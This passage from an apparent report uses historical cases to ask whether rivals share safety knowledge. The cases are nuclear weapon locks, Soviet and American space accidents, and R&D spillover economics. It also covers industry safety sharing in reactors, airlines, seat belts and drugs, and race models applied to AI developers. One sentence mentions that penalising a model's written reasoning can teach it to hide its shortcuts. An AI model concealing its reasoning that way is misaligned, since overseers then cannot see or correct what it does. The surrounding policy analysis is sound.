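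Jeffrey Ding explains the difference partly by how complicated the technology was. A competent engineer who hears that a combination lock can cover an arming socket can design one without further help. Later locks were part of the weapon's electronics and had to resist an expert with plenty of time. Building one takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is usually learned by working with someone who has it. The teacher also has to discuss the lock without revealing how the weapon works. Scientists from rival countries will attempt this only if they trust each other, and that trust usually comes from earlier work together.

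The Russian case fits this explanation. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. By then Americans worried more that a Russian warhead would go missing than that they might help Russia improve one. This is the clearest case of a shared danger outweighing the fear of helping a rival, although Russia in the 1990s was a much weaker rival than the Soviet Union had been.

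### Refusing China and Pakistan

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was "eager to learn", while the United States was eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The two countries' weapons laboratories cooperated for part of the 1990s, but this ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The fear of helping a rival outweighed the benefits of cooperation, even though a Chinese accident could have harmed Americans as much as a Russian one.

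Official contact later resumed and then lapsed again. According to NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear security, the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since disrupted official engagement. Experts from both sides still met there in July 2026.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get one of them. The Bush administration considered sharing permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but decided against it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The administration believed the law forbade sharing them. It gave Pakistan other help instead, such as training for the weapons' guards.

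RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes another worry among American policymakers, that Pakistan might keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them, which could raise the total risk. The same risk compensation made Gan's laboratories speed up when safety research improved. Pakistan, in turn, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Americans disable the weapon. A country that builds its own lock from a published idea doesn't have to worry about a hidden switch.

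RAND draws much the same lesson from these cases as Jeffrey Ding does. Past contact between experts made it easier to help the Soviet Union, and the lack of it made it harder to help China and Pakistan. But four cases are too few to be sure. In most of them, trust, politics and the law all favored the same outcome, so any of the three could account for much of the pattern.

### The death of Valentin Bondarenko

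In space flight, the Soviet Union had knowledge that might have helped the Americans and kept it secret. On March 23, 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was finishing ten days alone in a pressure chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. According to Oberg's *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (1988), Bondarenko removed some medical sensors, wiped his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol, and threw the cotton wool away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate. His suit caught fire, and the doctor outside couldn't open the hatch for several minutes, until the pressure had fallen. Bondarenko died within hours.

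The Soviet Union hid the accident and removed some former trainees from official photographs. Émigrés published garbled accounts in 1982 and 1984. The newspaper Izvestia reported the accident in April 1986, twenty-five years after the fire and nineteen years after three American astronauts died in a similar one.

That fire broke out on January 27, 1967, during a rehearsal on the launch pad at Cape Kennedy. Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft, which held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The fire used up all the oxygen in the cabin in about 25 seconds, according to the U.S. Senate committee that reviewed the accident. The hatches opened inwards. Opening them took at least ninety seconds even under routine conditions, and it took the rescuers about five minutes.

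The Soviet and American cabins both contained material that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or effective firefighting equipment. Given these similarities, Oberg thought Soviet secrecy may have led to three American deaths, because simply knowing that such a fire had killed a cosmonaut "might have been enough" to prevent the American one.

### What American engineers already knew

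American engineers had plenty of warnings of their own. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, which reproduces a chapter of an official NASA history, describes two from 1964. Emmanuel Roth reviewed the research on cabin atmospheres for NASA and warned that most fabrics, even supposedly flameproof ones, would burn in pure oxygen. Frank Hendel of North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote in a professional journal that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad" and that nobody knew how to put out a fire in pure oxygen.

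In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles counts at least seven oxygen-related fires at American test facilities before the Apollo 1 fire. Three happened during unoccupied tests of Apollo life-support equipment. The other four were in occupied military chambers, and one of those killed two Navy divers in 1965.

NASA still didn't class the rehearsal as hazardous, a label it kept for tests with fuel, explosives and similar dangers. Its officials told the Senate committee that they thought they had removed everything that could start a fire. Experience had encouraged them. NASA's review board found that the same spacecraft had already held pure oxygen above normal air pressure four times, for more than six hours in total, without trouble. The committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" in an excerpt that NASA reprints as its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*.

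News of Bondarenko's death would have had to overcome that confidence. It would have been more vivid than a journal article, and about a cosmonaut rather than a diver. But his fire started with alcohol and a hot plate, and the Apollo cabin had neither. Officials who believed they had eliminated every source of ignition could easily have decided that the accident didn't apply to them. Charles concludes that one more lesson would probably have made no difference, and the evidence supports him. Four days after the Apollo fire, with the news everywhere, two Air Force technicians died in a fire in another pure-oxygen chamber.

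### When secrecy did more harm

Soviet secrecy about spacewalks probably did more harm than secrecy about oxygen fires. In March 1965 Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk and nearly died, because it was so hard to hold on and move about outside the spacecraft. Officials said publicly that it had been easy, and cosmonauts did not admit otherwise for nearly ten years. Oberg argues that NASA therefore underestimated the problem, and in mid-1966 an American astronaut ran into the same trouble and was nearly lost. By then the Americans had made only one spacewalk. They had far more experience with oxygen fires, so they would have learned much more from an honest account of Leonov's spacewalk than from one about a fire.

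NASA didn't always apply the lessons available to it, either. In 1971, three cosmonauts died when their Soyuz 11 capsule lost its air on the way home, and Soviet crews then began wearing pressure suits for launch and landing. NASA considered stricter rules for its remaining Moon flights but decided its existing precautions were enough. According to Charles, shuttle crews did not get comparable suits until after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

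The Soviet Union relaxed its very strict secrecy when it and the United States planned to dock their spacecraft in orbit in 1975. Soviet engineers told American colleagues about the air leak that had killed the Soyuz 11 crew, a detail that Oberg says the Soviet press had never published. They became more open because American astronauts would be boarding a Soyuz, and the same fault could now kill people from both countries. This shared danger was smaller than that of an accidental nuclear war, and the two countries had taken it on more deliberately.

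| Safety knowledge | Who had it | When the other side learned it | What the other side did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic locks for nuclear weapons | United States | Within a year | Had its own locks later, perhaps for its own reasons |
| Complex locks and related methods | United States | Russia from 1994; China and Pakistan refused | Hard for outsiders to know |
| The 1961 chamber fire | Soviet Union | After 25 years | Too late for Apollo 1 |
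| Difficulty of the first spacewalk | Soviet Union | After nearly 10 years | Too late for the 1966 spacewalk |
| Cause of the Soyuz 11 deaths | Soviet Union | Within four years | No routine suits on the shuttle until after 1986 |

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between ideas and tacit knowledge fits AI safety fairly well. Penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts, and this lesson is like the basic lock because a rival can act on it after reading a paragraph. Methods for interpreting a model's internal workings may be more like the later locks, if using them well takes long practice and close knowledge of the model. Rival countries could exchange warnings and simple methods at a distance, but would probably need years of contact between their researchers to share the rest. RAND recommends starting that contact before anyone knows exactly what it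 will be for.

AI safety methods reveal more to a rival than a PAL did. RAND points out that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so. Research on models' internal workings has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that human feedback, too, makes models more useful as well as safer, and that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons involve military secrets. It identifies shared protocols and ways of verifying what the other side is doing as more promising areas for cooperation.

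RAND also suggests starting with less technical subjects, such as how to report accidents. In January 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might also learn from China. The Apollo case suggests that such reports help only if companies accept that somebody else's accident could happen to them, and a leader with a long run of successes may be the least willing to accept this.

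RAND argues that withholding these methods could be worthwhile even if Chinese researchers would soon discover most of them, because a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to protect methods that also make models more capable, but a poor reason to withhold warnings, which do the most good during those months.

During the Cold War, each of the two governments controlled every weapon and spacecraft on its side. Kennedy could order locks for all the weapons in NATO, and Moscow could do the same for Soviet ones. Nobody has that authority over AI developers in several countries, let alone over everyone who downloads an open-weight model. But AI companies probably can't hide as much as two secretive states could. Researchers change jobs, customers test the products, and outsiders can examine open-weight models, so a fatal accident at an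 AI company would be unlikely to stay secret for twenty-five years.

The nuclear safety measures also didn't require the leader to give up time, the sacrifice that matters most in the free-riding argument. The United States could lock its weapons, tell its rival how to do the same, and stay just as ready for war. These cases therefore support the earlier point that a leader facing a shared hazard may want rivals to copy it, but they can't show whether it would slow down to make itself safer.

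Space flight is a closer parallel, because both the United States and the Soviet Union badly wanted to be first to the Moon. In April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who had worked on the heat shield and later emigrated, wrote that all four test flights had gone wrong and that the design bureau knew it needed more time. By his account, which Oberg quotes, the Communist Party ordered the launch anyway. If Yevsikov was right, the engineers already had the safety knowledge they needed, and the race kept them from acting on it.

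After the two accidents, both countries paused crewed flights. The United States waited about twenty months after the Apollo fire and still landed on the Moon first, in July 1969. It kept its lead through a delay far longer than any AI company has announced, but the Soviet Union was repairing its own spacecraft for most of that time.

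## Safety knowledge between competing firms: reactors, airlines, cars and medicines

AI developers compete for customers, so two governments that could each command a whole country are an imperfect model for them. Economists have measured how much competing companies learn from one another's research, and several industries have decades of experience with sharing safety lessons or failing to share them.

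### How fast rivals learn, and what copying saves

In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly their technical information leaked. He found that within 12 to 18 months rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process, and that within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked. Building on a rival's findings takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure this, and puts the typical lag between companies at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

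Copying also costs more than the word "free-riding" suggests. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical experience that could not be learned from a patent. These costs include factories and marketing, so they cover the equivalent of safety practice as well as safety knowledge.

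Patents did little to stop imitators, who copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The innovators had developed the products anyway, mostly because they expected to profit even after imitators arrived. The leader in the earlier worked example makes the same calculation.

Widely known techniques can still spread slowly. Mansfield found that in coal, steel, railways and brewing, all the major companies generally took more than ten years to adopt an important new technique. Companies adopted sooner when the technique was more profitable and required less investment. Safety practices that mainly protect outsiders add little to a company's profits, so they will probably spread more slowly.

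### Who gets the return on research

Mansfield and his colleagues also estimated the returns on 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly routine. The median return was 56 percent a year for society but 25 percent for the innovating company. Two consultancies, Nathan Associates and Foster Associates, repeated the study with 20 innovations each and found wider gaps.

Such studies can't easily separate two effects of a company's research, which gives other companies ideas but also takes their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close each pair of companies was in technology, based on the fields of their patents, and in the market, based on the industries in which they made their sales. A company's research should help companies that use similar technology but sell different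 things, and hurt those that sell the same things but use different technology.

Good news about a technology might lead every company in the field to spend more on research and grow at the same time, even if none benefited from another's research. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They concluded that the benefit from the spread of knowledge outweighed the harm from lost customers, and that society's return on research was at least twice the company's own.

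In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and increased the number of companies from 705 to 1,985. They estimated that an extra dollar of research and development (R&D) was worth, per year, about 58 cents to society and 14 cents to the company that spent it.

| | Yearly return to society | Yearly return to the company |
|---|---|---|
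| Mansfield, 17 innovations (median) | 56% | 25% |
| Nathan Associates, 20 innovations (median) | 70% | 36% |
| Foster Associates, 20 innovations (median) | 99% | 24% |
| Lucking and colleagues, extra R&D at 1,985 companies | 58% | 14% |

AI developers work on similar technology and compete in the same markets, so both effects apply to them. In Lucking and colleagues' main estimates, a company's market value rose by about 3 percent when companies with similar technology increased their R&D by 10 percent, and fell by a little under 1 percent when its competitors did the same. But when they used the tax credits to guard against coincidence, the benefit shrank to about 1 percent, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. An AI company may therefore learn a lot from a rival's research without being better off overall.

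Mansfield, in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, reports that the gap between the two returns was wider for important innovations and for those that rivals could imitate cheaply. The evidence covers only about 20 innovations. If the pattern holds more generally, a simple published method that prevented a catastrophe would have one of the widest gaps. Mansfield also cites Dasgupta and Stiglitz's theoretical objection that competition can push companies to do research too fast. AI companies can do too little safety research and also build stronger models too fast.

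In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer provide the most direct evidence that spillovers discourage research. They linked 800,000 scientific papers by companies to the patents that later cited them, and found that companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. The American Economic Association notes that in 1990 a company's patents were as likely to cite its own research as a rival's, but that by 2015 citations of rivals' research were twice as common. The free-riding argument predicts this pattern. However, a rival that uses a company's chemistry to make a better product only harms the company, while a rival that adopts its safety methods also protects it if they share a hazard.

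### Why a laggard needs research of its own

So far, a laggard appears to do best by spending nothing and reading what others publish. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that this doesn't work, because a company needs to do research in order to understand other people's. Leaving out what companies learn from universities and other outsiders, their model of a company's useful knowledge is

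own research + γ × θ × rivals' research

Here θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks, and γ, the company's absorptive capacity, is the share of that leaked knowledge it can use. Because γ rises with the company's own research, a company that does none learns nothing from its rivals, however much they publish.

Suppose, as an invented example, that rivals do 100 units of research and a laggard that does 10 units of its own can use 40 percent of what leaks. If half of the rivals' research leaks, the laggard ends up with 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 units of knowledge. If only a tenth leaks, it ends up with 14. The same 10 units of effort yield more knowledge when more leaks, so spillovers give a laggard a reason to invest. They also make research less rewarding for the company whose findings leak, so total research can rise or fall. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers within an industry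 can raise its R&D, contrary to what economists had usually assumed.

The evidence gives this some support. Their later statistical tests, summarised in AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, found that companies spent more of their revenue on R&D where spillovers were larger. Lucking and colleagues found that when a company's technological neighbours increased their R&D by 10 percent, its own R&D rose by a little over 1 percent relative to its sales. Mansfield found that companies with larger R&D budgets were quicker to adopt other people's technology. A serious AI laggard is therefore likely to employ some safety researchers even if it plans to copy. But research done to copy may be cheaper and narrower than research done to discover something, so this weakens the free-riding argument without refuting it.

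### When competitors trade what they know

Rivals may also give something back for what they learn. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. All ten companies in the main sample traded production know-how, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. They expected a favour in return and avoided companies that had nothing to offer. Von Hippel also included an eleventh company because others had named it as an exception. It let no visitors into its plant and said it had nothing to learn.

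Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. Let *R* be what a piece of know-how is worth to a company when its rival has it too, and Δ*R* the extra value when its rival doesn't. Each company starts with one piece. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, each gets 20 if they trade and 14 if they don't. A company that takes without giving gets 24 and leaves the other with 10, so each is tempted to cheat, but they do better by trading if they expect to deal with each other again. If Δ*R* is 15, each gets 25 by keeping its secret and only 20 by trading, so they don't trade.

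Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely swapped most know-how with rivals, but stopped when a competition for a big government contract approached and resumed once someone had won. Secrecy usually gained them little because a rival could work out the answer itself, but just before a contract it didn't have time. Von Hippel also found that electricity and gas companies shared a great deal because they served different regions. He mentions chemical companies that told one another about the hazards of dioxin.

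Companies are likely to share safety lessons more often than other research, because being the only one to know about a hazard often has little commercial value, and a rival that receives a warning can give one in return. These reasons applied to different degrees in the five industries that follow.

### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but noticed it in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.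 Nobody had the job of sending it, although doing so would have cost almost nothing and given away nothing of commercial value.

The accident damaged every operator's prospects, because the public and the government didn't distinguish much between utilities. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect each American plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer charges more for plants that do badly. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to every plant.

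Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for how the operators saw themselves. It describes one operator that ignored INPO's inspectors. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. Peer pressure worked only after the federal regulator used its legal powers to shut the plant in 1987 because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment of their managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

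American law also requires every reactor operator in the country to help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. An accident can even close plants abroad, as when Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

Operators in other countries followed in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It also sends teams to inspect its members' plants, but it has no single national regulator or insurer to back it up. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Operators everywhere could have learned from this, but the defences at Fukushima, whose owner was a member of the association, were still too low for the tsunami that struck twelve years later. The association has since made its inspections more frequent.

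American reactors ran at under 60 percent of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s, largely because they broke down less often and had shorter shutdowns. INPO was only partly responsible, since the regulator had also become stricter. Much of the safety practice paid for itself through the extra output, which made it easier to spread.

Most of these utilities were regional monopolies when they began sharing, so they weren't rivals in the usual sense. That changed when states opened their electricity markets and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power competitively. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these reactors then ran more, and Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no general decline in their safety. The companies kept sharing after they began to compete, although a company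 selling electricity doesn't win customers by having a better-designed reactor.

### Airlines and other airlines' accidents

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

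The United States responded with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. In return, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system works much like the confidential channel in Ding's model of warnings.

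Airlines now also pool data from flight recorders. Since 2007, an independent organisation has held the American data and let each airline compare itself with the average without seeing any single competitor's record. A joint group of airlines, manufacturers and regulators uses such data to decide which hazards to tackle first. The group reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent in the decade to 2008, though better aircraft and stricter rules also contributed.

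Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, studied share prices and found signs that after a crash some passengers switched to competing airlines while others flew less. A crash could therefore benefit a rival on the same routes, even though it reduced demand for flying. Airlines still share safety knowledge, probably because they fly much the same aircraft and the next accident of the same kind could kill their own passengers. Accident investigators also publish their findings whether or not the airline wants them to.

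Aircraft makers have been less reliable than airlines. In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a large order to Airbus, and decided to update its old 737 instead of spending longer on a new design. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had software that could push the nose down when a single sensor failed, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 this software helped cause a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people. Within about ten days Boeing and the regulator had told airlines how to respond to the fault, but the planes kept flying. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed another 157 people.

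### Volvo's open patent

In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Most earlier belts crossed only the lap or the chest. Bohlin's crossed both, and people could fasten it with one hand. Volvo patented the design but let other manufacturers use it without paying.

In 1967, Bohlin published strong evidence that seat belts worked, drawn from 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. People without belts had died in crashes at every speed, but nobody wearing one had died in a crash below about 60 miles an hour. Competitors could use the design for free, the part was cheap, and they had good reason to think it worked.

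Other companies still took years to follow, and did so in large part because of government rules. American carmakers made simple front lap belts standard in their 1964 models, after several states had passed seat-belt laws. Federal rules required front shoulder belts from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced its belt, but many manufacturers met them with a separate strap that few people fastened. The combined belt became standard in American cars with the 1974 models. Carmakers delayed partly because they doubted that safety would sell. Ford had advertised it heavily in 1956, with disappointing results.

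Fitting the belts wasn't enough, either. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. States began to require it, starting with New York in 1984, and the share rose to about half by 1990 and is now about nine in ten, so most of the benefit came decades after the knowledge was freely available. The American road safety agency estimates that wearing a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of death in a car by 45 percent.

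Volvo gave up licence fees but did not lose any time, and it gained a reputation for safety that it still advertises. This is a small-scale version of Amodei's race to the top, except that competitors could ignore Volvo's example until the law changed.

### Drug developers and a rival's failed trial

A company may stop developing a drug after a rival abandons a similar one. Joshua Krieger (2021) studied these decisions in *Trials and Terminations*. A rival's exit leaves one competitor fewer, which makes it more attractive to continue, but the rival's drug may have failed for a reason that also applies to the company's own. Krieger compared projects affected by such news with similar unaffected ones, before and after the news arrived, and found that the discouraging effect was stronger. When the failed drug treated the same disease in the same way, companies became more than twice as likely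 to abandon their own.

Pfizer paid for a trial of its heart drug torcetrapib that showed competitors which danger to look for in their own drugs. It stopped the trial, which had about 15,000 patients, in December 2006 because 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Roche and Merck kept developing drugs that worked on the same protein. They checked whether their drugs raised blood pressure, as Pfizer's had, and found that they didn't. Roche gave up in 2012 because its drug brought no benefit. Merck's worked slightly, but the company decided in 2017 not to seek approval.

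None of this required generosity, because companies have to tell investors about a failure this large, and American law requires them to publish the results of most trials. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41 percent of the trials they checked had reported results within the one-year limit. Companies also need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, so a company that ignores a rival's warning is likely to waste money on a drug it can't sell.

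The drug industry's experience is encouraging for AI because a rival's failure can slow a company down even when success would be worth billions. But a failed drug trial measures one clearly defined harm in thousands of patients, while an AI company that reads about a rival's misbehaving model can more easily decide that its own model is different.

### Responsible Care, where free-riding won

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other risks. Members had to sign up to stay in the association, but in the programme's early years nobody from outside checked whether they followed the codes, and the association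 didn't expel those that fell short.

This gave every member a chance to free-ride. If the programme improved the industry's image, a company that had changed nothing would benefit as much as one that had spent millions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this happened. They used the toxic releases that American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. They compared each factory's total with the amount expected for its size and industry, and asked whether members improved faster than other chemical companies.

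The members were dirtier to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. Pollution fell across the industry, so members did make progress, but the programme doesn't appear to have caused it. Dirtier companies may have found it harder to improve, so the comparison isn't perfect. A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for companies choosing whether to join and reached a similar result, estimating that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent.

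The same two economists found a very different effect on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership made accidents about 69 percent less likely. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If both estimates are right, members used the shared knowledge where it protected them but neglected it where it mainly protected others. The association has since required members to have outside auditors certify them.

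### What went with spreading

| | Did one firm's failure harm the others? | Cost of adoption | Enforcement | Did safety knowledge spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Yes, through public trust, regulation and a shared bill | High, but better running repaid much of it | Inspections, insurance prices and a regulator that could close plants | Widely in the United States; less reliably abroad |
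| Airlines | Partly; rivals could also win passengers | Low for warnings, higher for equipment and training | Strong regulators, and protection for people who report | Quickly, once there was a channel |
| Seat belts | Hardly | Low | None at first, then laws on fitting and wearing | The design at once; its use over decades |
| Drug trials | No, but the same flaw could ruin a rival's drug | Giving up a project | Approval before sale, and duties to disclose | Yes, and companies acted on it |
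| Responsible Care | Yes, through the industry's reputation | High for pollution control | None in the early years | The codes reached every member; pollution control did not improve faster |

Shared harm alone doesn't explain these differences. Reactor operators and chemical companies both feared that one company's disaster would turn the public against their whole industry, and both set up a common programme. The reactor programme had inspectors, financial penalties and the backing of a regulator, and it covered only a few dozen companies. The chemical association had about 180 members and no way of finding out which were cheating. Seat belts and drugs show that safety knowledge can spread between companies even when one company's accidents barely harm the others, if the knowledge is cheap to use or ignoring it costs them money.

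Companies also needed a channel for sharing warnings. People at Davis-Besse and United Airlines had knowledge that would have prevented a disaster elsewhere, and no competitor wanted it kept secret. A useful warning from one AI company may likewise fail to reach its rivals, even if nobody objects to sending it.

None of these industries offered a compounding lead. A reactor that closes for six months loses revenue, but it makes the same electricity when it reopens, and its competitors haven't become permanently better at making reactors in the meantime. An airline that grounds its planes can win its passengers back. Drug developers come closest to a race, because an early drug can earn a great deal before others arrive. Being first can also help with the next drug, as when Merck developed its second statin, a type of cholesterol drug, from its first. But latecomers can still win. Lipitor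 was the fifth statin on the American market and became the best-selling.

The aerospace engineers may therefore be the better guide to a close AI race. They stopped swapping know-how before a big contract because their rivals had no time to find the answer themselves. If an AI lead compounds, a few months' head start could stay valuable for years, and laboratories would always have the same reason for secrecy, at least about methods that also make models more capable.

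## Whether developers are more careful when ahead or behind

The free-riding argument predicts that a leader will be reluctant to slow down, because it could lose its lead, and that laggards will benefit from its safety work without contributing. It doesn't predict how careful the laggards will be. They could relax and rely on the leader to make everyone safer, or they could take more risks to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the runner-up chooses less safety than the leader. The leader always wins in that case, so the runner-up's carelessness does no harm, but in a real race a careless laggard might get lucky and win.

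### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising by one level each period. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Below that, extra power improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy its strongest version, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has no weaker version, so it can only wait or risk deploying its strongest.

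The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. Here *e* is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Because *e* is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

To simplify, suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Otherwise nothing happens and it loses. Gambling is then worth −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e*, which is better than −*e* when

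e > d / (p + d)

If *d* is 11 percent and the laggard's technology would win 5 percent of the time, the laggard gambles only if enmity is above 0.69. If the technology would win 20 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.36. In the full model, waiting is more attractive because the laggard may still catch up, but the decision still depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's technology works.

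The most dangerous laggard is therefore desperate but capable. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner slightly too far behind to win without cutting a corner. A runner who is far behind gives up, and runners who are level have less need to cheat. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough, catching up lowers the risk of disaster, because the laggard can then compete with a version of the technology that it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the laggard holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

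A laggard that takes risks can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, but it has this reason to hurry only if that disaster would harm the leader too.

Stafford and colleagues work out what happens when the technology becomes safer for both states, although the laggard in their model can't copy the leader's safety research. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its strongest version before level 3 if that has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. A safety method that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. At high enmity, states are more often reckless already, so the same method is more likely to help.

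Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings make a large difference. The worry that a rival would use a small advance to justify a gamble therefore gives a leader a reason to keep it private, separate from any concern about who paid for it.

### What each side knows about the other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. A state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer no longer wins every time. State 1's chance of beating state 2 is

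1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 5, and 88 percent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness plays the same role here as the cost of delay in the earlier worked example.

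States compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut corners when they learn they are close, so news of a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the main simulation, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous therefore depends partly on their assumption that luck plays no role.

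Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the late 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, and it is hard to say which rival South Africa was nearly level with. The missile race is the most instructive case because the United States rushed to catch up when it was actually ahead. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI companies could make the same mistake, because they keep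 their best models private and each can only guess what the others have.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Suppose neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9. If the two states' precautions count equally towards safety, each takes 45 percent less care than if only the winner's counted, unless it was already taking every possible precaution. Each state's precautions slow it down, but it gets only part of the benefit. Leaders and laggards therefore both free-ride on their rival's safety practice.

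### An experiment with people

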